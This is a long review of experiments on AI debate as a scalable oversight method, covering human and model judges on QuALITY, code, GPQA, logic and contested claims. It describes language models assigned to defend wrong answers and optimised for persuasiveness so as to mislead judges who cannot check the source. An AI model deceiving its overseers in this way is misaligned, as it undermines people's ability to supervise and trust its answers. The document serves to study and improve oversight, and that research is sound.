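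Michael and colleagues offer some evidence that debate has a further benefit. Consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined, yet judges did worse with them. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less evidence to make a point. That is plausible, but the debaters' quotations may also have been more relevant. The dishonest consultant in the Pashkov case filled page after page with quotations but left out the lines that would have settled the matter. To separate the two explanations, judges would have to see both debaters' quotations without the arguments or the story, which did not happen in any of the four conditions in 2023.

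Debate length is a weaker explanation for the difference in results than it seems, because the human debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not many more than the two in the second 2022 study. Michael and colleagues put more weight on the possibility of another round, which meant that debaters did not know when a debate would end. Testing this would require comparing debates of the same length, some in which the debaters know when the debate will end and some in which they don't.

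The 2023 judges also gave the arguments more attention. In the pilot for the two-round study, the judges who went on to the main experiment took a median of 73 seconds to reach their first judgement from the opening material and 56 seconds more to reach their second. The 2023 judges wrote replies, asked for particular passages and often came back to a debate over several days. That alone might have made them more accurate, whatever the rules. It would not explain the gap between debate and consultancy, though, because the same pool of people judged both.

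The raw accuracies are hard to compare across the studies. Judges reached 84% in 2023, against 72% in 2022 after reading two rounds of argument. But the 2022 judges could abstain, and among those who gave an answer, 78% were right. The 2023 questions also came only from those on which every careful reader had agreed, so fewer of them were ambiguous. Michael and colleagues say that the figures are not comparable.

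Hiding the story is the change with the most support from later work. Kenton (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, reports that with models as judges, debate beat answering the question directly when only the debaters could read the text, but gave mixed results on tasks where nothing was hidden. The judge's questions look less essential, since *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested debates with and without them, and both versions beat consultancy. Neither study repeats the NYU experiment with one rule changed at a time, so how much each change contributed in 2023 remains unknown.

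## Language models as debaters before human judges

In the NYU experiment, GPT-4 argued so poorly that adding a second GPT-4 debater did not improve judges' accuracy. Two later projects, the first at Anthropic and the second a collaboration led from University College London, tried to improve language models' debating. Both used hidden-text debates on QuALITY, in which only the debaters can read the story.

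### A first trial with Claude 2

In late 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic reported on whether Claude 2, then the company's main model, was good enough for research on debate. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, and another language model acted as judge. A program marked which quotations appeared in the text, and the judge was instructed to trust only those.

On 500 questions with two options each, the judge was right 73.1% of the time, and 77.7% after training on other questions. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the wording of the answers probably made the correct one easier to pick. The arguments added only about 6 to 11 percentage points to the 67%.

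Radhakrishnan had hoped that judges would become more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but found no strong effect and attributed this to the limits of current models. Accuracy also fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other, so skill could outweigh the advantage of defending the truth. Radhakrishnan proposed using people as judges as one of the next steps.

### Three rounds and a quotation checker

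Akbir Khan, John Hughes, Dan Valentine and colleagues had language models debate before human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, released in February 2024. The paper won a best paper award at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's leading models in late 2023. By 2026 far more capable models had replaced it, so the results show only how debate worked with models of that time.

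Each debate lasted three rounds. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word. They were told to present an opening case, then attack the opponent's argument, then reply to the opponent's criticisms. They could plan each argument in private notes that the judge never saw.

Khan and colleagues chose three rounds because that was the fewest that allowed a real exchange, and because the NYU judges had often stopped too early. Each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per round and a consultant up to 300, so either kind of transcript contained at most 900 words of argument.

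The quotation checker compared each marked quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Judges saw exact matches in green and the other quotations in yellow. Khan and colleagues expect debates on other subjects to need their own kind of trustworthy evidence, such as experimental data in a debate about physics.

### Choosing judges without an answer key

The researchers recruited 30 people through the annotation company Pareto and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits practised on 24 easy questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answers afterwards. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories without learning the answers.

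The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, along with anyone whose written explanations they had rated as poor, which left 21 judges. They did not select by accuracy because that would have required an answer key for the hard questions. They later found that ranking the judges by accuracy gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement. Selecting by agreement can only work when most judges are usually right, because if most of them shared a mistake, it would remove the people who had avoided it.

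The main experiment had four conditions:

- **Static debate:** the judge reads a finished debate.
- **Interactive debate:** the judge can comment or ask questions between rounds.
- **Static consultancy:** the judge reads a finished conversation in which GPT-4-Turbo questions the consultant.
- **Interactive consultancy:** the judge questions the consultant directly.

As in the NYU study, the researchers randomly assigned each consultant to defend the correct or the incorrect answer. They generated a new transcript for each judge, so judges of the same question read different debates. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions, again without learning the correct answers.

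### Measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues wanted to know whether debate would still work as debaters improved. They measured debating skill by persuasiveness, which is how often a judge picks the debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so they had the two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides the second time, and averaged the results.

They then convert these win rates to Elo ratings, a system developed for chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the expected win rate of the debater rated E₁ is

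1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Suppose debater X beats debater Y in 80% of debates when X defends the first answer listed for each question, and in 40% after they swap answers. X's average win rate is 60%, which gives it a rating lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answers were correct. Only differences between ratings matter, so the researchers set the rating of an ordinary Claude 2.1 debater to zero. Their best version of GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141, so it should beat that debater about 69% of the time.

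Although the goal is accurate judges, debaters are rewarded for persuasion because this penalizes conceding, which loses debates and lowers a debater's Elo rating. Language models trained to be honest sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when their instructions told them not to. A debater that always conceded in this situation would give the judge perfect accuracy in the experiment, but it would be useless on questions to which the model didn't know the answer.

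Later studies have also used the measure. Kenton calculated Elo ratings for debaters with Gemini models as judges, and *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses the same win rate with swapped sides on QuALITY.

### Making a model more persuasive

To compare debaters of different skill, the researchers built 20 of them from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Claude. They varied skill by using different models and by applying two methods that leave the model unchanged.

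In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N drafts of its next argument. A second model, without access to the story, receives each draft alongside a stand-in opposing argument that only asserts its answer is correct. It estimates the probability that a judge would choose the debater's answer, and the draft with the highest estimate goes into the debate. In one example, a debater argued that a story's narrator did not admire Ildwar Gorb, a man who poses as an alien to get a job. The second model gave one draft a 99.98% chance of persuading the judge and another 95.4%, so the debater used the first. For GPT-4-Turbo, the gains from adding drafts levelled off at 16.

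In critique-and-refinement, a model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, another model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the argument. This was less effective than choosing among several drafts. A GPT-4-Turbo debater choosing among four drafts won 56.6% of its debates against one revising with the best of 16 criticisms. Criticism also made debaters concede more often, because a debater defending a wrong answer could get advice that was impossible to follow.

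The researchers ran a four-round tournament between 20 debaters, pairing those with similar records. This took 40 matches, compared with 190 if every debater had played every other. GPT-4-Turbo judged each match on 291 questions.

### How accurate the judges were

The main comparison between debate and consultancy used GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts per argument. Khan and colleagues report these accuracies for judges who could not read the story:

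| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Human judges had an error rate of 12% with debate, compared with 22% with consultancy. The difference was significant in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). The 953 judgements came from only 21 people and 47 questions, so they carry less information than 953 independent judgements would. The 60% accuracy of unaided judges was measured on a separate set of 24 questions, so the gain over unaided judges is less certain than the gain over consultancy.

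The researchers ran seven smaller trials while refining the experiment, and these give better reason to trust the result. Debate beat consultancy in every trial that compared them, and accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% despite changes to the prompts, models and word limits.

The first of these trials used GPT-4 without best-of-N sampling or criticism, so these methods cannot fully explain why Khan and colleagues found a benefit with GPT-4 debaters when the NYU group had not. The fixed number of rounds, different prompts and stricter choice of questions may all have helped. Every untimed reader had agreed that the chosen questions were clear.

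A model judge that could read the full story reached 92.5% accuracy. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between that judge and one with no help, and consultancy closed about 13%.

The 92.5% also shows that judges' accuracy under consultancy depends heavily on how consultants get their answers. If GPT-4-Turbo had been free to choose its own answer after reading the story, a judge who simply believed it would probably have been right more often than the people who judged debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy can look artificially weak when a consultant must defend an answer it would not endorse.

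### Quotations again

Khan and colleagues read all 161 judgements in which people chose the wrong answer. In 67% of the mistaken debate judgements, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy judgements, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These were also the most common problems in the NYU sessions with human experts.

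The researchers then tested the quotations and arguments separately, which the NYU group had not done in its hidden-text debates. With GPT-4-Turbo as debater and judge, the judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments and most accurate when it saw only quotations. Showing it the arguments along with the quotations made it much less accurate than showing it the quotations alone. The arguments gave the dishonest side room to explain away the evidence. The researchers kept them in the main experiment because they made the debates more natural for people to read.

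This is the clearest evidence so far that hidden-text debate works mainly by getting two opponents to search the same text for evidence. But the judge was a model, and people may benefit more from arguments than a model does. In the survey, most human judges said they relied on quotations, but 56% also found longer arguments easier to judge.

### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

In the tournament, debaters earned higher ratings when defending correct answers than incorrect ones, and this advantage grew with a debater's overall rating. The researchers then had each model debate a copy of itself on new questions. The judge found the correct answer more often when the debaters were higher rated. This also held when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, although both were less accurate than GPT-4-Turbo.

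In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending incorrect ones. Choosing the most persuasive of many drafts therefore helped dishonest consultants more, and they had no opponent to expose them. In debate, the same selection improved both sides, and the honest side evidently had better drafts to choose from.

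The NYU group had seen a similar pattern when it compared GPT-4 with human experts, but the comparison covered only two levels of skill and was too small to be conclusive. Khan and colleagues compared many debaters, which gives much stronger evidence, though mostly about model judges. The link between rating and accuracy was also weaker when a different model from the judge chose among the drafts.

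There is less evidence for human judges. The researchers ran one trial with two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four drafts per argument (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 (rated −60). People were less accurate with either than in any of the trials with GPT-4, though some of the drop could be because this trial used different questions. The two weaker debaters produced very similar results despite having ratings much further apart than those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, so a rating based on what persuades a model may be a poor guide to what persuades a person.

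Radhakrishnan's earlier test, which used weaker models, did not find that stronger debaters made judges more accurate. The effect may have been easier to see in Khan and colleagues' tournament because it included a wider range of debaters. Radhakrishnan's test also gave each debater only one statement, so even a skilled honest debater could not rebut a lie. This limit is unlikely to be the main reason the results differ, because Khan and colleagues found that model judges did best after just one or two rounds.

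### Asking questions and knowing when to doubt

Human judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, since a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate to whatever is still unclear.

Judges' questions may still be useful. These judges could intervene only twice, whereas an NYU judge could keep asking for a particular passage. The debaters were also poor at finding the best quotations, which limited how much a good question could help. Of the judges surveyed, 44% thought that more than three rounds would be useful.

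Judges gave their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%, and could not choose 50%. They were better calibrated in debate than in consultancy, and tended to be underconfident. In static debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were correct. Their overall accuracy was 88%, so they must have been right on about 77% of the remaining questions, where their confidence was 70% or lower.

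This caution is useful if someone can set the doubtful cases aside for further checking. At every confidence cut-off the researchers tried, the answers above it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. Model judges were overconfident in both.

Pooling several people's judgements, giving more weight to confident ones, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. Each person had read a different debate on the same question, so pooling may have corrected for both debaters' poor choices of quotations and judges' mistakes. Khan and colleagues could not tell which correction mattered more. Pooling would be an expensive way to supervise a model, since reaching 98% took six judges per question.

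### An abstract that claimed too much

The original abstract stated that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". When the researchers announced the paper on a forum for AI alignment research, one reader liked the work but thought this sentence went too far. All the results came from one reading task, in which the debaters knew more than the judge but did not need to be more intelligent. Future models may also reason better than the people supervising them.

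The reader also understood that debate had failed on other tasks. The paper should therefore be read as showing that the researchers found a case where debate works well, not that they picked an interesting task and debate worked on it. A more natural test would use physics questions with nothing hidden and a judge weaker than the debaters, and compare the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy alone.

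A co-author agreed that other tasks were needed and promised to qualify the abstract. The final version of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, from July 2024, adds "On the QuALITY comprehension task" to the abstract. The paper's page in the conference proceedings still has the original wording.

Another reader, who had not yet read the paper, objected to the title for the same reason. This reader said that people working on AI governance might see only the title and assume the result was general, and that changing "Leads" to "Led" would have avoided this. The first critic disagreed, saying that the abstract has enough room for qualifications, unlike the title. Both critics questioned how far the result extends, but neither questioned the result for QuALITY.

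The co-author gave little weight to the failures on other tasks because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had not trained any models. At the time, only models at the level of GPT-4 could judge debates reasonably well, which made it hard to find debaters clearly more capable than the judge. The co-author proposed having GPT-4 judge debates between copies of GPT-5, once that model existed, with no hidden text. If debate then failed to help GPT-4 on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, the co-author would count that as evidence against debate.

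## When the judge lacks skill or knowledge and no text is hidden

A hidden story creates an expertise gap that is unusually easy to close. A judge who hasn't read *The Cool War* can still understand the line about the invoice when a debater quotes it. But a judge who can't program may have a whole program on the screen and still not know what it does. Quoting the code won't help, so this judge needs an explanation and has to decide whether it is right.

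Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind raise two further doubts about QuALITY. First, extra rounds did not make judges more accurate in the earlier debates between language models, so the task may give little advantage to a debater who exposes flaws in an opponent's case, which is central to how debate is supposed to work. Second, the judges had software that verified quotations, and people supervising an AI system that reasons better than they do may have no such tool.

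### Non-programmers judging code

The NYU group tried to create a wider gap in 2024 and described the attempt in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*. Judges with no programming experience saw a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, one correct and one made up by GPT-4. They had to say which output the function would produce. Language models acted as the debaters and consultants, and the judges could search the web to check the models' claims.

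The team ran two small pilots with five people who had already judged debates in the study by Khan and colleagues. In each pilot, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, for a total of ten of each. The first pilot used easy functions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the expert. The second used harder functions, like those used in job interviews, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the expert.

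| | Pilot 1, debate | Pilot 1, consultancy | Pilot 2, debate | Pilot 2, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Average confidence in the correct answer | 75.5% | 82% | 65.5% | 70% |
| The same, with an honest consultant | – | 84% | – | 65.6% |
| The same, with a dishonest consultant | – | 80% | – | 87.5% |
| Turns | 5.5 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| Web searches | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

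Judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. If judges were equally accurate in both formats, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in three, even assuming every session was independent.

Both mistakes in the first pilot's debates concerned the same function, which looks as if it converts a number to another base. As printed in the post, it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it, so for the number 8 and base 3 it returns 222. The other option was 22, which is 8 written in base 3. A judge who relied on the function's apparent purpose, or looked up number bases, would have found support for 22, the wrong output.

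The second pilot's consultancies were a weaker test than they appear. The average confidence figures are consistent with each other only if eight of the ten consultants were honest, so a judge who believed every consultant would have scored 80%.

The team stopped because the experiment needed dishonest experts who could exploit a layperson's ignorance, and these models could not play that role. GPT-4 Turbo argued in generalities. For example, one function counted the sentences beginning with the word "I", so the correct output for "Hello world" was 0. The consultant defending 1 appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition", and the judge took such language as a sign that the consultant had no evidence. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. With those instructions removed, it still refused or changed sides on many easy questions. It did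 so less on harder questions, but the honest side also made more mistakes on them. The team also gave the models a step-by-step record of what the program did, altered for the dishonest side to support the wrong output, but this improved the arguments only slightly.

The judges' comments show that a correct verdict did not always mean the method had worked. One judge worked through the computation, so there was no expertise gap on that question. Another accepted a correct answer, without much confidence, because the consultant kept giving the same evidence however the judge phrased the question, which a dishonest consultant could also do.

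The judges rarely searched the web, and searched badly when they did. Some searched for variable names, which programmers make up and which have no fixed meaning. The poor searching worried the team because a skilled liar could invent false but consistent rules for Python, and a judge with no outside source couldn't tell they were false. A commenter suggested asking both models what to search for.

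According to the post, the pilots are not evidence against debate, because the accuracy of consultancy shows that the setting was not a valid test. The team had included consultancy partly to check for this, and the argument is reasonable if the aim is to study deception. But a researcher who discards every setting in which consultancy works will be left with those in which debate has the most room to outperform it. The team thought that a model without training in honesty, or one trained to argue for falsehoods, might make the design work, but it had no such model.

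### Questions that a search engine can't answer

Members of the NYU group had already written questions with a larger gap. In 2023, David Rein, Michael, Bowman and colleagues released GPQA, which the benchmark directory labindex describes as made for experiments in scalable oversight. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the dataset, gives its main figures. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so guessing would score 25%. People who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly, or 74% after discounting questions they later recognised as flawed. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, despite spending more than 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access.

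An example question on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) leaderboard asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell apart two quantum states that last a billionth and a hundred-millionth of a second. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and the uncertainty is roughly a constant of nature divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, this is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, and only one of the four options is larger. The formula is easy to find online, but a person has to know to look for it.

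Most published scores cover the Diamond subset, 198 questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts did not. GPT-4 scored 39% when the dataset came out. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on these questions because scores have levelled off near the top. The directory labindex cites an estimate that 5% to 10% of the questions are invalid, so many of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The experts' score of 65% can't be fairly compared with these scores because it covers all 448 questions, while the Diamond subset includes only questions that experts got right.

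This rise makes GPQA more useful for oversight experiments with human judges, but less useful for those with model judges. In 2023, no model could answer enough of the questions to serve as the expert. The best models now answer nearly all of them correctly, and could debate them in front of people who can't answer them. But a weaker model can no longer easily stand in for those people, because even GPT-5.4 Nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models, gets 77.5% on the Diamond subset by itself.

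### Weaker models as judges

When Kenton and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, smaller models were still far enough behind to serve as judges. This let them test debate on nine datasets, with 128 questions from each and two options per question. In three of the datasets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see:

- QuALITY;
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles;
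- a version of GPQA in which the debaters could read an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

In the other six, everyone saw the same material, so the judge could be at a disadvantage only by being a weaker model. They were MMLU, the ordinary version of GPQA, school mathematics, logic puzzles, questions that invite common misconceptions, and college-level questions about images.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the experts, and debates lasted three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each judge also answered the questions without help. On the hidden-text tasks, each judge answered them again after reading the article.

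Debate beat consultancy in all three types of task, although for images the main text and an appendix disagree on whether the difference was significant. This is a low bar, since a dishonest consultant can drag a judge below what that judge would have scored alone. The comparison with direct answering shows whether the judge gained anything:

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, text hidden | Debate against direct answering, text questions with nothing hidden |
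|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest. But all of them did better still when they read the article themselves, so the debate passed on only part of what the text contained. With nothing hidden, one of the four judges improved, but the improvement would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four judges. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as the most informative cases, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. They think debate helped GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro slightly or not at all.

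An analysis of 24 wrong verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from debates with no hidden text, suggests why. Twelve of the debates were on logic puzzles, and in 11 of those the judge made an error of logic, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument. The other 12 concerned common misconceptions, and in six of those the question was ambiguous enough for the dishonest debater to find a reading that suited the wrong answer. In the hidden-text debates, by contrast, judges most often went wrong because nobody had shown them the decisive passage.

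Few changes to the procedure mattered. One round worked as well as three, and choosing the best of four drafts did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Asking judges to reason in writing before deciding either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge who works through the problem alone pays less attention to better reasoning from the debaters. More persuasive debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts when a text was hidden, but there was little sign of this when no text was hidden.

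The result may understate what debate can do. Developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom train them to judge arguments, which favored the direct condition. Kenton and colleagues expect that some training in judging would help. The debaters were also prompted but not trained to win, whereas the 2018 proposal depends on what models would learn from many debates.

### Letting the expert choose a side

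In *Open consultancy* (March 2024), the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a tougher comparison condition than ordinary consultancy. The expert picks a side and defends it, the judge estimates the probability that this side is correct, and that probability is the expert's reward during training. After training, the expert's choice becomes the answer, without a judge.

The method relies on the best case for the correct answer convincing the judge more than the best case for the wrong one. When it does, even an expert rewarded only for convincing the judge scores higher by choosing the correct answer. Roger argued that the method can beat debate when judges are erratic. Suppose a judge rates arguments for correct answers at 55 out of 100 on average and arguments for wrong answers at 50, with random variation of about 20 points. A judge who compares one argument of each kind will prefer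 the one for the correct answer only about 57% of the time. An expert trained on thousands of such ratings would learn that correct answers score higher on average and choose them every time.

If the wrong answer is easier to defend, the same training teaches the expert to choose it every time. A commenter who works on scalable oversight thought this likely for hard questions. A layperson might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational, or an equally plausible proof that it is irrational, but a debate would present both and force a choice. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate with very capable AI systems, but thought it unclear when and on which tasks the difference would start to matter.

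Another commenter, who had worked on the debate experiments, explained why the experiments assigned answers at random. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by accepting whatever it chooses, without supervising it. Random assignment starts the judge at even odds, which makes it easier to see how much information each method provides. The commenter added that debaters could also choose their answers, so a fair comparison would be between open consultancy and an open form of debate.

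Kenton and colleagues tested both. In their open debate, one debater defends the answer that the model would give if asked directly, and its opponent defends the other. They reused their existing transcripts rather than running new sessions. They kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice, and in each debate they identified the debater whose assigned answer matched it. The model chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

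In open consultancy, judges found the expert about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they were slightly less accurate when the expert had chosen correctly and much more accurate when it had not. This need not raise overall accuracy. When the expert is right on 84% of questions, the judge's accuracy is

0.84*a* + 0.16*b*,

where *a* is the judge's accuracy when the expert is right and *b* is the judge's accuracy when it is wrong. An opponent has to add more than 5.25 points to *b* for every point it takes from *a*, or the total falls. On the hidden-text tasks, open consultancy did come out ahead. On the others, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges did worse with open debate.

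Kenton and colleagues still favour debate, because a judge who always agrees with the expert will reward its existing mistakes during training. This standard differs from overall accuracy and makes sense if the purpose is to correct a model, but someone who only wants an answer may do better to trust the expert.

Roger questioned the open results in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' summary, which prompted the team to look for bugs and publish corrected plots. The corrections mainly raised judges' accuracy in open consultancy. Roger also pointed out that the experiment did not test the original proposal. Nobody had trained the consultant to be convincing, so the experiment could not show whether such training leads a model to defend what it believes or whatever is easiest to argue convincingly.

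Recchia and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a study with people. Laypeople questioned a model, in effect judging open consultancies. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand made them more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall.

### A critic who is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues went further in 2026 by letting both sides choose what to argue. One model writes a solution to a problem and defends it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The problems came from programming contests and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and nothing was hidden from the judge. They compared this with open consultancy, the same procedure without the critic.

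The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's verdicts. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Checked, without critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
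| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, where it was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge kept checking. In the last two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. Because these two differences occurred together, the five pairings can't show which matters more. The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved, to 7.3 points, when the judge had simpler instructions.

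One problem in *When does debate help a weak judge?* asked for a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The solution rejected only totals below *n*. Working alone, the judge tested it on the supplied examples and approved it. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, so three points can never give a total of 3. The judge confirmed this and rejected the solution.

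In the other case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly wrote in it that the program treated zero as a special case, and dismissed the objection. A non-programmer could have made the same mistake, but people and weak models may not fail equally often. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that debate made human judges more accurate, with nothing hidden from them, but gave weaker models no comparable gain in most settings.

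## Judges who already believe one of the answers

The NYU judges had never heard of Pashkov, so they had no opinion about why he sold arms to some Cubans. People who supervise AI systems on medicine or public policy will often have opinions already. They may then show confirmation bias, favouring information that supports what they believe and discounting the rest. Recchia and colleagues also discuss automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. The two biases push a judge in opposite directions when the machine contradicts the judge's own answer.

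Two studies asked people what they believed, showed them a debate or a consultancy, and then asked again.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks, and half were sceptical. They judged whether 121 claims were true or false, including the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims' true-or-false labels against scientific papers.

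OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants. It received relevant sources to cite, so it had evidence that the judges lacked. Sessions had three rounds and lasted about 11 minutes, and judges could ask questions. As in the NYU study, consultants defended a randomly assigned answer. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead at the end |
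|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Debate's overall lead over consultancy was significant (p < 0.01). Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its lead was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical judges because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate. The abstract describes these leads as improvements in accuracy, which makes debate seem to have helped mainstream judges three times as much.

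The lead among sceptical judges was not significant (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01. A test of whether the two groups responded differently to the two formats was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

Mainstream judges seem to have trusted consultants more. According to the paper's breakdown of the consultancies, they gave the wrong answer after 71% of sessions with a dishonest consultant, compared with 53% for sceptical judges. With an honest consultant, mainstream judges were right 86% of the time and sceptical judges 82%. When a consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge changed it in about 60% of sessions. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist, but from these figures, they seem to have given in too easily at least as often as they resisted.

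The study is also a weaker test of prior beliefs than it appears. Sceptical judges were right about 62% of the claims before their debates, almost the same as mainstream judges, so they usually had no mistake for debate to correct. A person's general views on COVID-19 evidently did little to predict whether they would misjudge a particular claim.

### Technologies that people know little about

Carro and colleagues tied the specific question more closely to the general belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. For each, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific statements that followed from them. For example, someone who believes nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft should also believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger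 flight in the 1970s. The true statement in this pair is that it banned such flights.

The study kept responses from 507 people, recruited online and told not to look anything up. Each judged a single case, so nothing learned in one debate could affect another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts, with three turns of up to 100 words. Its advantage was what it already knew, not access to a hidden text. When the honest side in the supersonic debate described Concorde's commercial service, the dishonest side replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

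General beliefs mattered much more here. Before the debate, people with the true general belief chose the correct specific statement 61.7% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people with the false one. Debate raised these figures to 70.2% and 44.4%.

Across all 92 people in the debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Among the 80 people in consultancies, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, which makes its gain hard to compare with the change in the consultancy group. The changes in accuracy differ by about 19 points, but the final accuracies differ by only about nine.

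Nineteen of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer switched to the correct one, and four of the 38 who began with the correct answer abandoned it. At those rates, a group that started at 51.3% correct would have finished at about 63%, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. By this estimate, the lower start accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain.

Two other conditions provide a better check. In both, people read the same kind of debate and answered alone before a group discussion. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

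| What people saw | People | Before | After | Switched to correct | Switched to incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All three debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

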